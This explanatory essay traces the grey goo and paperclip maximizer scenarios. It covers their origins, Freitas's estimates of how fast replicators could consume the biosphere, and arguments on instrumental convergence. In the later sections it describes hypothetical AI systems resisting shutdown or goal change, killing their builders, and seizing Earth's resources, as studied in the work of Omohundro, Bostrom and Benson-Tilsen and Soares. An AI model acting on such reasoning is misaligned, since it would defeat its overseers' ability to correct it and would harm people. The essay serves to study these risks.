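# Grey goo and the paperclip maximizer: two images of runaway matter conversion

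## What are grey goo and the paperclip maximizer, and who first described them?

Grey goo and the paperclip maximizer are two imagined disasters in which machines turn the matter of the Earth into something worthless. Grey goo is a mass of microscopic machines that build copies of themselves out of living things until little material is left. The paperclip maximizer is a single, extremely intelligent machine whose only aim is for as many paperclips as possible to exist, so it takes the planet apart for raw material. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced grey goo to the public in *Engines of Creation*, his popular 1986 book about nanotechnology. Both the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, have a claim to the paperclip example, which dates from 2003 or a little earlier.

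Both stories end with a dead planet, but different kinds of machine cause it. Grey goo consists of replicators, which make copies of themselves from materials around them, as bacteria do, or as a robot would if it could build another robot from scrap. A replicator and its copies run their copying routine wherever they find material, without needing to predict the future.

The paperclip machine is an optimizer, a system that compares possible actions by their expected results and picks those that score highest on its goal. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry, states the scoring rule exactly. The score (the machine's "utility function") is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds that each one lasts, over the whole lifetime of the universe. If the first clip lasts t₁ seconds, the second t₂ and so on, the score is

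U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …

and the machine takes the action from which it expects the largest U. A thousand clips that last one second count for as much as one clip that lasts a thousand seconds. The machine does not have to survey every possible action. It is enough that, of any two whose consequences it has worked out, it always prefers the one that it expects to yield more paperclips.

*Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018) is a podcast transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In it, he reduces the machine to two factual questions, which are how many paperclips a given plan would produce and which plan would produce a great many. A system that keeps answering these questions and acts on the answers is a paperclip maximizer, and it need not be malicious or believe that paperclips are good.

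The definition also doesn't require great intelligence. According to Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer*, a machine with roughly human abilities might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start making them, none of which would threaten the planet. The catastrophe requires a superintelligence. Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines this as an intellect far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, including scientific creativity and social skills. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it could only play chess. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify either. They achieve things that no individual could, but they are too loosely organized to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community". Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligence would run on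 a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else.

### Drexler's warning about accidents

In *Engines of Creation*, a mostly hopeful book, Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, the building of products by machines that place molecules exactly. He called such a machine an "assembler." Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, later estimated that a basic self-contained assembler, with two manipulator arms and a simple onboard computer, would need at least about 70 million atoms, giving it a mass close to that of the smallest living cells. One machine of this size could build almost nothing in a useful time, so Drexler wanted assemblers that could first build more assemblers, and this self-replication introduced the danger.

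Drexler described it in a few short paragraphs, which Freitas reprints. He wrote that artificial "plants" with leaves no better than the solar cells of the day could crowd out real vegetation and cover the land with foliage that no animal can eat. Artificial "bacteria" able to digest anything could drift on the wind like pollen, multiply quickly and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He observed that people already had trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies, and that replicators might be tougher than either. He concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers."

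Drexler attributed the name "gray goo problem" (his spelling) to insiders in nanotechnology, who he said already used it. The replicators might be neither grey nor gooey, but he thought the name was apt because machines able to wipe out life might still be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass, and could win the evolutionary contest without having any value.

Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, preferred the term "ecophagy", the consumption of an ecosystem. He accepted that the danger deserved study and calculated how fast such a process could run, but he disagreed with Drexler, who had allowed that a simple laboratory accident might be enough to cause it. Freitas argued that a machine able to live off every sort of living matter would be so hard to design that it was very unlikely to arise by accident alone. He thought somebody would have to work towards it for a long time,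 or breed it in deliberate experiments with artificial life.

### The paperclip goal in Bostrom's paper

Bostrom's 2003 paper is only a few pages long, and he calls it a cartoonish sketch. Paperclips come up twice.

The paperclips first appear in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. One item is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom gives a reassuring example and an alarming one. A superintelligence might have the single overriding goal of serving humanity, with no wish to rebel. It might equally have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and strongly resist any attempt to change it. The paperclips are used here only to show how wide the range of possible goals is. Bostrom has not yet described anyone making a mistake or anything happening to the Earth.

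Three sections later, Bostrom returns to the example to show how things could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, producing a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It starts turning first all of the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities", so in the original version most of the planet becomes factories rather than paperclips. Bostrom then describes a subtler failure, a false utopia that people might welcome now but that would turn out to have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

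Bostrom does not describe how the machine would convert matter, but he lists technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop. The list begins with mature molecular manufacturing, for which he cites Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, and also includes self-reproducing interstellar probes. A reader in 2003 who wondered how any machine could rebuild a planet would have found a likely means in Drexler's technology.

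### Who said "paperclips" first

Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden in the summer of 2003. On 11 March that year, Yudkowsky had already used the same example on the Extropians mailing list, which was for people who expected technology to transform human life. He described the kind of hostile AI that worried him as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal looks stupid to people only because they judge it with a full human moral make-up.

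The dates suggest that Yudkowsky used the paperclip example first, but this evidence is weaker than it seems, because authors write conference papers well before they deliver them and Bostrom may have had his draft by March. Yudkowsky mentions the paperclips in passing and doesn't present them as a new idea. He may have used them in an earlier message, discussed them with Bostrom, or thought of them as he typed. Bostrom cites two other works by Yudkowsky in the paper but credits nobody for the paperclips.

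When Sam Harris asked in 2018 who originated the paperclip maximizer, Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me", but allowed that it could be Bostrom. He explained that somebody had searched the mailing list's archives for him, and that if the idea began on that list, he was the first to say "paperclip". According to MIRI's transcript of the conversation, he recalled somebody asking what right people had to constrain minds smarter than themselves, since whatever such minds created would surely be worthwhile. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might end up with an effectively random goal, best satisfied by a tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. He complained that people retelling the idea had turned it into a story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe.

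That recollection does not match the March 2003 message very well. The message mentions manufacturing paperclips but not molecular shapes. Either Yudkowsky wrote something earlier and fuller that nobody seems to have found, or his memory of what he meant became more definite over fifteen years of argument. The difference matters for more than credit, because the problem in the factory version is the goal that the designers chose, while in the molecular version it is a process that gave the machine a goal nobody chose.

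Volunteer editors have not settled the matter either. Successive versions of the Alignment Forum's entry credit Bostrom, then conversations between the two men around 2003, then Yudkowsky's post to the Extropians. By April 2023 the entry had a new title, given on GreaterWrong as *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, which matched Yudkowsky's account of what he had intended but is poor evidence about 2003. In the messages and papers known so far, Yudkowsky was the first to use the word, and Bostrom was the first to describe a machine that converts the Earth and then space. It is still not known whether one took the idea from the other.

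### Earlier machines that used up the world

Neither man invented the idea of a machine that consumes everything in pursuit of a narrow task. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, is usually credited with a version about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. A machine told to prove it might take over all of the Earth's resources to build more computers. In a larger version, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* traces the idea only "possibly" to Minsky, and with different phrasing. Yudkowsky had already discussed that scenario in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long 2001 treatise on designing a benevolent machine. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks described a similar case, in which a superintelligence given a mathematical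 problem converts the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

The paperclip example added a pointless goal. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is worth having, so a listener might half-sympathise with a machine that went too far to get one, but not with a machine that turned a planet into paperclips. The Alignment Forum's entry gives paperclips' lack of emotional weight as a reason for choosing them, and contrasts them with curing cancer or winning wars. In Yudkowsky's account of the original exchange, he similarly wanted an outcome that even a very broad-minded observer would find worthless. Drexler had used crabgrass for the same purpose in 1986. He was answering the idea that whatever wins an evolutionary contest must be an advance, while Yudkowsky was answering the idea that whatever a superior mind wants must be worth wanting.

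Grey goo draws on older technical work. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could, in principle, construct a copy of itself. A 1980 NASA summer study, whose proceedings Freitas co-edited, considered self-copying factories on the Moon. Drexler imagined a replicator the size of a microbe that could feed on living things.

### One circle of authors

Around 2000, the people who worried about replicators were largely the same ones who worried about superintelligence. They met on the Extropians mailing list and at the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology.

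In March 1999 the list was arguing over which danger would arrive first. den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quotes Yudkowsky's forecasts: a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and an AI able to improve itself beyond human level around 2020. Den Otter thought Yudkowsky was overrating nanotechnology and underrating superintelligent "Powers", and proposed escaping by spacecraft. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, replied that if he had to choose between "ravenous goo" and a Power, he would gamble on the Power, since it might turn out benevolent and goo could never decide not to eat anybody. At that stage he saw AI as a rescue from grey goo. He later gave up the optimism behind this view, and in a December 2004 mailing-list message, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, he counted his old belief in the inevitable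 benevolence of superintelligence as a mistake.

Freitas's study of grey goo reached the list in May 2000. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked him for bringing numbers to a debate that had relied on generalities, then raised several concerns. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, sided with Finney, arguing that the global defence Freitas described would need some of the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, and that far cruder replicators could destroy the world long before anyone built it. Yudkowsky also endorsed Finney's suspicion that Foresight had made a political decision to play down grey goo, although he signed the message as a Senior Associate of Foresight. In the paper, Freitas thanks Yudkowsky for comments on earlier drafts.

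A year later Bostrom (2001), in *Existential Risks*, told the Extropians that he had presented his survey of threats to human survival at the latest Foresight gathering. In a notice on Foresight's site, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he suggested that the survey might grow into a Foresight white paper and mentioned that he had paid particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. The survey, which includes the example of the giant calculating device, ranks nanotechnology and badly programmed superintelligence among other dangers.

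Bostrom was still worried about nanotechnology when he gave his advice in 2003. He reasoned that if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it and then face superintelligence, but if superintelligence came first, it might remove the danger from nanotechnology. In the paragraph after the one about paperclip factories, he concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care.

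## How fast could mindless replicators convert the living world, and what would slow them?

Drexler's warning that replicators could reduce the biosphere to dust within days rests on simple arithmetic about doubling. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints this arithmetic from *Engines of Creation*. Drexler pictured a replicator with several robot arms, a reader for a tape of building instructions, some chemical processors and a simple computer. He estimated that these parts would contain under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. Placing a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions.

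If a replicator and all its descendants each build a copy every 1,000 seconds, the population doubles 36 times in ten hours, to over 68 billion. Drexler calculated that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. But he imagined them in a bottle of chemicals, and pointed out that the chemicals would run out long before then. Replicators loose in the living world would also run short of resources, and Freitas's 2000 paper was the first systematic attempt to work out when.

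### Growth with nothing in the way

If replicators have all the food they can use, their total mass after a time t is

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass, e is about 2.718 and τ is the replication time, which a replicator needs to build its own mass again. The formula assumes that every new part starts working at once. If a copy has to be complete before it can build anything, as in Drexler's example, 2 replaces e and growth is somewhat slower.

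Freitas started with a single machine of 70 million atoms, which weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. For the final mass, he estimated that living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon, or 23% of a total biomass of 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. Drexler's designs consist largely of diamond-like carbon, so the biosphere could supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines, with the rest left over as sludge. The time to get from one mass to the other is

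t = τ ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 76 τ

An arm that places a million atoms per second would handle 70 million in a little over a minute, which Freitas rounded up to τ = 100 seconds. The biosphere would then last 7,600 seconds, just over two hours. If copies had to be complete before they started work, conversion would take 109 doublings, or about three hours. Freitas also tried τ = 1 second, which gives 76 seconds, but thought this probably unachievable because the arms would have to move a hundred times faster and the extra heat would cause mistakes. He cites a tiny force sensor that misreads 0.2% of the time at room temperature and 3% of the time at 500 K (227°C).

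Replicators that keep doubling would do nearly all their damage at the end. Ten doublings before they finish, they would have only about a thousandth of their final mass.

### Travel and crowding

A population can't grow into places that it has not reached. Freitas assumed that replicators would drift at about the average wind speed, 10 metres per second, which is also close to the top speed of a powered flyer of that size. For N release points spread evenly over a planet of radius R, he estimated the travel time as at least

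t = √(4πR² / N) / v

With one release point this comes to about 26 days, which Freitas rounds to 30. With 100 points it is about three days, and with a million about 40 minutes. He concluded that travel does not prevent a very fast conversion, because somebody could scatter replicators from aircraft all over the world. That is true of an attack, but an accident in one laboratory has only one release point, so the time needed to spread by wind would alone lengthen the conversion from two hours to most of a month.

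Crowding slows growth further. Michael Lorrey (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to the Extropians list, compared the replicators to a colony of microbes in which only those at the edge can feed. Machines in the middle must eat their neighbours, shut down or travel outwards, and the distance increases with each generation. Freitas had noted the same effect in a sentence, and Freitas and Merkle later worked it out for self-copying factories that can't move. One layout they describe, made of square units on a flat surface, contains 2n² − 6n + 8 units after n cycles, so Drexler's 36 cycles would produce 2,384 machines instead of 68 billion. Replicators that blow about in the wind would multiply much faster than this, but their growth would still be slower than exponential wherever they settled thickly.

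### Food and fuel

Living things don't contain elements in the proportions that most published nanomachine designs need. Freitas compared eight elements and found sulphur in shortest supply. It makes up 3.65% to 7.98% of the designs but about 0.2% of the human body, which he took as typical of life. A replicator would have to digest 19 to 41 times its own mass to collect enough sulphur, so Freitas lengthened the replication time by the same factor. At worst, replication takes 4,100 seconds instead of 100, and the conversion takes three and a half days instead of two hours.

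Sulphur would also limit the final mass of the machines. All living matter contains roughly 10¹³ kg of it, enough for a tenth to a quarter of the machines that the carbon would allow. This limit would not save much life, since the replicators would have to take apart almost all living matter to get that sulphur. They might find more in soil and rock, or a designer might build machines that don't need it. Freitas presents the shortage as a limit on early designs.

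Fuel is less of a problem at first. Each square metre of land carries about 10 kg of living matter, which contains around 10⁸ joules of usable chemical energy, ten times what sunlight delivers on a cloudless day. Burning the entire biosphere would use only 0.5% of the oxygen in the air. But their diamond would hold more chemical energy than the leaves and wood it was made from, so the replicators would have to burn some of their food to convert the rest. Freitas doubted that they could turn all the carbon into machines on chemical energy alone. The unused carbon would escape as carbon dioxide, and the organisms it came from would still be destroyed.

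### Waste heat

The limit that Freitas relied on most is heat. Building a replicator releases energy, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The power that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature T. For a nearly black Earth it is 2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ watts, of which 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts has to carry away the heat of sunlight. The remainder is available for waste heat from replicators. If the last replication cycle releases E joules, Freitas's equation 4 gives its shortest possible length as

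t_last = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

Without replicators, the two terms in the denominator balance at 281 K (8°C), a little colder than the real Earth because Freitas leaves out greenhouse gases. He then allows 4°C of warming, which he considers close to what climatologists would notice immediately. At 285 K the denominator is 9.7 × 10¹⁵ watts. He uses Drexler's estimate that ordinary, wasteful methods of molecular manufacturing would release about 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of product. His result is 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

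The arithmetic needs some correction. Over 5 × 10⁷ seconds, 10¹⁶ watts supplies 5 × 10²³ joules, or 100 MJ for every kilogram of the Earth's biomass. But in the last cycle Freitas describes, the replicators have already converted half of the biomass, and consuming the other half would take about 10 months.

Freitas also counts the cycles inconsistently. Once the planet reaches the temperature ceiling, the replicators' total power can't increase, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In total, the heat-limited cycles last about twice as long as the final one. He includes this factor of two when he calculates 7 months for a ceiling of 300 K (27°C), but not when he gives 20 months for 285 K. The two errors cancel at 285 K, since twice 10 months is 20 months, but the 300 K figure should be less than 4 months instead of 7.

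A bigger problem is that the replicators' food does not contain 5 × 10²³ joules. Freitas himself estimates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, and machines that live on biomass cannot give off five times the energy in it. Sunlight could power some of their work, but the equation already counts all the sunlight as heat. The estimate is too high because Drexler's 100 MJ applies to each kilogram of finished machine, while Freitas applies it to each kilogram of biomass, only 23% of which can become machine. Applying it to the machines alone gives 1.2 × 10²³ joules, close to the energy in the food.

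Equation 4 then gives these times for the whole heat-limited stage:

| Temperature ceiling | Waste heat the Earth can shed | Time for Freitas's 5 × 10²³ J | Time for 10²³ J, the energy in all biomass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 9.7 × 10¹⁵ W | 20 months | 4 months |
| 300 K (27°C) | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ W | 3.7 months | 3 weeks |
| 373 K (100°C) | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 16 days | 3 days |

The last row shows roughly the fastest replicators could work without boiling the water in the biomass they consume. Heat would still slow the process from hours to days, weeks or months, but the figure of 20 months is probably about five times too long.

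Heat would limit growth early. At τ = 100 seconds and 100 MJ per kilogram, each kilogram of replicators gives off a million watts. With a ceiling of 300 K, the Earth can shed 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, enough for about 5 × 10¹⁰ kg of working replicators, or 0.001% of the biomass. A single machine's descendants would reach this mass in under two hours if nothing else held them back. From then on, they could add only about 500,000 tonnes per second, however quickly each one could copy itself, so growth would be linear instead of exponential.

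Freitas had reached a similar number a year earlier in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), where he estimated that the planet could tolerate about 10¹¹ kg of active nanorobots of any kind. The two estimates agree partly by luck, because in the earlier one he allowed about fifty times less waste heat and assumed machines that ran on a hundredth of the power.

There would be little warning from heat before the ceiling was reached. In the idealised case, the replicators' heat output would match humanity's entire 1998 energy use only 14 minutes before the planet reached 300 K. The useful warning time is the weeks or months after that.

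The limit also depends on the heat staying near the surface. If 10²³ joules spread evenly through the oceans, they would warm by only about a hundredth of a degree. Freitas replies that replicators feeding on leaves touch air and other leaves rather than deep water, and air insulates well. If the heat stayed in the biomass and the machines, it would raise their temperature by around 5,000 degrees. The limit would then be stronger locally than the global average suggests. He leaves out how far winds and rising air would carry the heat away, and says somebody should study it.

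Replicators could avoid overheating by working slowly, but then plants would grow back. Freitas estimates they would have to remove 0.4% to 10% of the world's biomass every year to outpace regrowth. Even the slowest successful grey goo would therefore finish within a couple of centuries or so.

### How wasteful would the machines be?

Finney objected mainly to the assumptions behind the heat limit. He called the 20-month case absurd because it requires grey goo to take over the biosphere unnoticed. People would notice the loss of New York even if the global temperature had hardly changed. He also objected to the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram, which Drexler had meant for systems whose designers were not trying to save energy. A replicator built for stealth would have to save it. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ per kilogram might be possible in theory. Finney calculated that 10 MJ per kilogram, which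 he considered only modestly better than plants, would cut Freitas's 7 months to about three weeks. With the corrected energy total, it would cut the heat-limited stage to under three days.

Robert Bradbury (2000), who had commented on drafts of the paper and prepared its web version, answered him the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. He agreed that the 20-month case was unrealistic and said it was meant to define a limit, but he disagreed about efficiency. Machines that waste little energy have to work in small, nearly reversible steps, which makes them slow, and he knew of no evidence that anything could be both efficient and fast. He also argued that early nanotechnology would do worse than living things, which had had billions of years to improve their chemistry.

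Both sides of this argument compared the machines with plants, using Freitas's figure of 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. That figure is a poor yardstick. Sugar stores about 40 MJ per kilogram of carbon, so the 38 MJ is mostly energy the plant keeps rather than loses as heat.

Bacteria make a better comparison. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) gives figures for *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, dividing every 20 minutes in rich broth. Each cell has a dry mass of 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ kg and releases about 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules for each of its 1.6 billion protein bonds, or about 5 MJ per kilogram of dry mass. England also derived a minimum heat output for any self-copying system and found *E. coli* within a factor of three of it. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) identifies a thermodynamic inconsistency in a generalised version of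 this limit and rejects limits of that kind. The 5 MJ figure comes from measured heat, so it does not depend on the disputed theory.

The figures for *E. coli* fit Finney's position better than Bradbury's. The bacterium takes twelve times as long to copy itself as Freitas's 100-second machine, as Bradbury would expect, but once heat limits the rate of conversion, that rate depends on efficiency rather than copying speed. A replicator as slow and as efficient as *E. coli* would reach the 300 K ceiling in about a day and finish a little over a day later. Wind would then be the tighter limit, because it takes a month to carry the replicator around the world. However, *E. coli* in broth gets its amino acids ready-made. Turning wood into diamond is different chemistry, and nobody has shown that a machine could do it for 5 MJ per kilogram.

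### Replicators in the air, on the seabed and on rock

Freitas also considered replicators that first multiply on something other than living matter. The most alarming, "gray dust", would float in the air, run on sunlight and take its carbon from carbon dioxide. Air contains almost no silicon or sulphur, so the machines would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Assuming that a single broken chemical bond disables a machine, Freitas found that each would need a thick graphite shield and a radius of at least about 275 nanometres to survive ultraviolet light long enough to leave sufficient offspring. It would copy itself in about 2,750 seconds. Starting from one machine, the dust would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days, which would be the first clear sign of it, and all sunlight about three and a half hours later, at 2.0 days. Growth would then level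 off because the machines would shade each other, and they would take another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon dioxide.

Finney called this "an amazingly virulent threat" and hoped machines made of only those four elements would prove impossible. Yudkowsky thought Freitas had been too generous to the defenders. Freitas assumed that one broken bond kills a machine, which is cautious when showing that nanomachines can work but not when estimating how fast hostile ones could multiply. A sturdier design would need less shielding, and a smaller machine copies itself faster. By Freitas's formulas, machines with a radius of 100 nanometres would darken the sky in about 18 hours.

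The two-day figure leaves out the wind, as Freitas acknowledges. At 10 metres per second, dust from one place would travel about 1,700 km in two days. Somebody would have to release the dust in many places at once to darken the whole world that quickly. A single release would darken one region first and take weeks to cover the rest of the planet.

Freitas's "gray plankton" would grow on the seabed, where methane deposits and dissolved carbon dioxide hold far more carbon than all living things, and would later come ashore to feed. He argued that monitors could detect it early by its heat, since a population of only 20,000 tonnes would cause a 1°C rise across the bottom 100 metres of water. This is too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that seawater is perfectly still and lets heat build up near the bottom. The Earth's own heat flow is ten times larger than the heat from that population,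 so in still water it would already produce a difference of about 10°C over 100 metres. Freitas reports deep-ocean gradients less than a tenth of that, so moving water must carry away most of the Earth's heat, and it would carry away the plankton's heat too.

On land, "gray lichens" would build themselves from silicon, aluminium, iron and other elements in ordinary rock. Rock contains very little energy, so they would depend on sunlight and could not grow downwards. If they covered every continent and worked at 30% efficiency, they would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things, and by then would have converted the top centimetre of the land.

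*Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) uses these variants to ask how astronomers might recognise a planet that grey goo had killed. It suggests looking for unusually large amounts of dust with grains of the same size, which might make the planet brighten sharply when lit from directly behind the observer, as the full Moon does.

### Why bacteria have not done it already

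Bacteria are self-copying machines that double in 20 minutes, and they already exist in enormous numbers. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* dismisses grey goo by comparing assemblers to them. One bacterium becomes more than a million in twenty generations, but bacteria cannot travel far unless something carries them, and they run out of raw material. Assemblers would have the same trouble. Bradbury made the related point that the living world is very diverse and no single organism has ever taken it over.

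This is good evidence that fast copying isn't enough. Freitas and Merkle write that exponential growth requires plentiful materials, energy and information, somewhere for waste to go, room to spread, and few deaths from wear or enemies. Bacteria rarely have all of these for long. But Drexler's replicators would be tougher and more omnivorous than any bacterium has ever been, so they would escape some of the constraints on bacteria.

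It is doubtful that one machine could digest every kind of living thing, make all its own parts and still copy itself quickly. Szabo (1994), in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, argued that there is probably a basic trade-off between generality and speed. Bacteria copy themselves quickly because other organisms in their food web prepare what they need. The simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, a partnership of fungus and alga that can live on bare rock, and it grows very slowly. A machine that general would resemble a lichen more than a bacterium. Szabo suspected that very fast robots would make only a narrow range of products and be unable to copy themselves.

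His argument counts against a replication time (τ) of 100 seconds for a machine that eats everything, although Freitas had already assumed that such a machine could hardly have fewer than 70 million atoms. The argument matters less for the total time, because even if each replication took a day, 76 replication times would be two and a half months. At a hundred days per copy, the total would be about 20 years.

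The trade-off also suggests that specialized replicators would come first. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk was a simple replicator that consumed one uniform, energy-rich material, and his main example was asphalt and tyre rubber. The world's roads held about 3 × 10¹³ kg of asphalt, equal to 0.6% of all biomass, and traffic would spread the replicators from place to place. Such a machine might ruin the road network, but it could not replicate using the materials in a forest.

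### Could it happen by accident?

Travel, heat and scarce elements would slow grey goo down, but none of these physical limits rules it out. The remaining protection against an accident is the difficulty of designing the machine, which some chemists doubt could exist at all. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research and advocacy group, lists five abilities that one tiny machine would need. It would have to move around, protect itself behind a shell, carry its complete blueprints and a computer to read them, break down whatever chemicals it met, and build new machines from the results. The group concluded that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of producing this combination by accident.

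The claim of "absolutely no risk" is stronger than the argument supports. Five difficult abilities are very unlikely to come together by chance, but the claim also assumes that nobody would build machines with four of them for some other purpose. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) calls the chance of an accidental design "vanishingly small" and infers that grey goo would have to be designed with malicious intent. But it relies on earlier work that Drexler co-wrote, and it does not calculate a probability.

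Freitas made the more careful judgement that such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident alone, which left open the possibility that artificial-life experiments could produce them. He thought these experiments might use genetic algorithms, which breed and select designs in a computer. Szabo had already suggested using such algorithms to find a workable replicator, because he thought the design might be too complicated for human engineers to produce or fully understand.

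## Why would a machine with a harmless goal use up everything?

Unlike grey goo, the paperclip maximizer has no copying routine. It would take the Earth apart only because it had compared that plan with others and expected it to yield more paperclips. The argument that it would choose such a plan has four steps:

1. The machine carries out whichever plan has the highest expected score.
2. Making and protecting paperclips takes matter and energy, so plans that gather more of both score higher.
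3. People, and everything they live on, consist of usable matter. People might also switch the machine off or change its goal, and either would mean fewer paperclips.
4. Nothing in the score counts against harming people, so a plan that kills everyone and yields one extra paperclip beats a plan that spares them.

Yudkowsky condensed this into an aphorism that the Alignment Forum's entry on the paperclip maximizer repeats: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." Human bodies would supply very little matter, since all living people together weigh less than a ten-trillionth of what the Earth weighs. But a machine that took the soil, the air and the sunlight would kill people whether or not it had any use for their bodies.

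The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained the reasoning with a chess robot instead of paperclips. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. It uses "drives" to mean tendencies that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Suppose a robot's score depends only on winning chess games. It can't win while unplugged, so plans that keep it switched on score higher. If it expects its builder to keep trying to unplug it, the best plan may be to stop the builder for good, since "nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder" (Omohundro, 2013, *Rational agents have universal drives*). The robot could also use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a conference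 talk given in March 2008, lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of them helps with nearly every goal.

### Almost any goal, much the same means

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split this reasoning into two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it could ultimately want, so a brilliant machine might have a trivial goal. By intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who plans carefully but doesn't mind any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be highly intelligent, and that a machine could similarly plan superbly even if it lacked whatever faculty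 would let it grasp moral truths.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system couldn't hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence. The thesis is also only about what is possible, not how likely anyone is to build a paperclip maximizer, though Bostrom thought a simple goal like that would be easier to build in than human values.

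The second claim is instrumental convergence. Certain means raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom names five: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns without feeling an urge to, for example, because filing helps them avoid trouble whatever else they want.

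Bostrom thought that even a machine that cared about only one small region of space would seek resources elsewhere. It could use them to build computers that plan better for that region, or to build defences around it. This would take little effort if one self-copying space probe could start the whole process. Expansion might not be worth the effort for a machine without such technology, or for one whose rivals had already taken everything within reach. LessWrong's *Basic AI drives* adds an exception for machines whose goals directly oppose the tendency, such as using as few resources as possible.

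These claims concern what a machine would choose, but a machine that people can easily overpower won't be able to act on its choice. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom therefore added a third premise, that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

### Why it would not leave people alone

One might expect a machine that doesn't care about people to ignore them, especially since most of the universe's matter is elsewhere. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tested this idea with a mathematical model. Their model world is divided into regions, and the machine's score is the sum of how well each region turns out. The machine can also extract resources in one region and use them in another.

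Their simplest example is a world of cells, each holding a 1, a 0 or an X, which stands for burnt-out matter. The machine scores points for 1s outside the region where people live, and nothing inside that region affects its score. Burning a cell yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. Using a unit of energy turns a 0 elsewhere into a 1. If the other regions start with at least as many 0s as the human region has cells, every optimal plan burns all the human region's cells, or all but one, because if two were left unburnt, the machine would have missed a chance to score another point.

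By the general theorem, every optimal plan takes resources from the region if the machine can take more than it permanently spends there, and if those resources let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. The machine would therefore take the Earth's energy as well as the far larger supply in space, unless stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would, citing Freitas's figure for the chemical energy in living matter.

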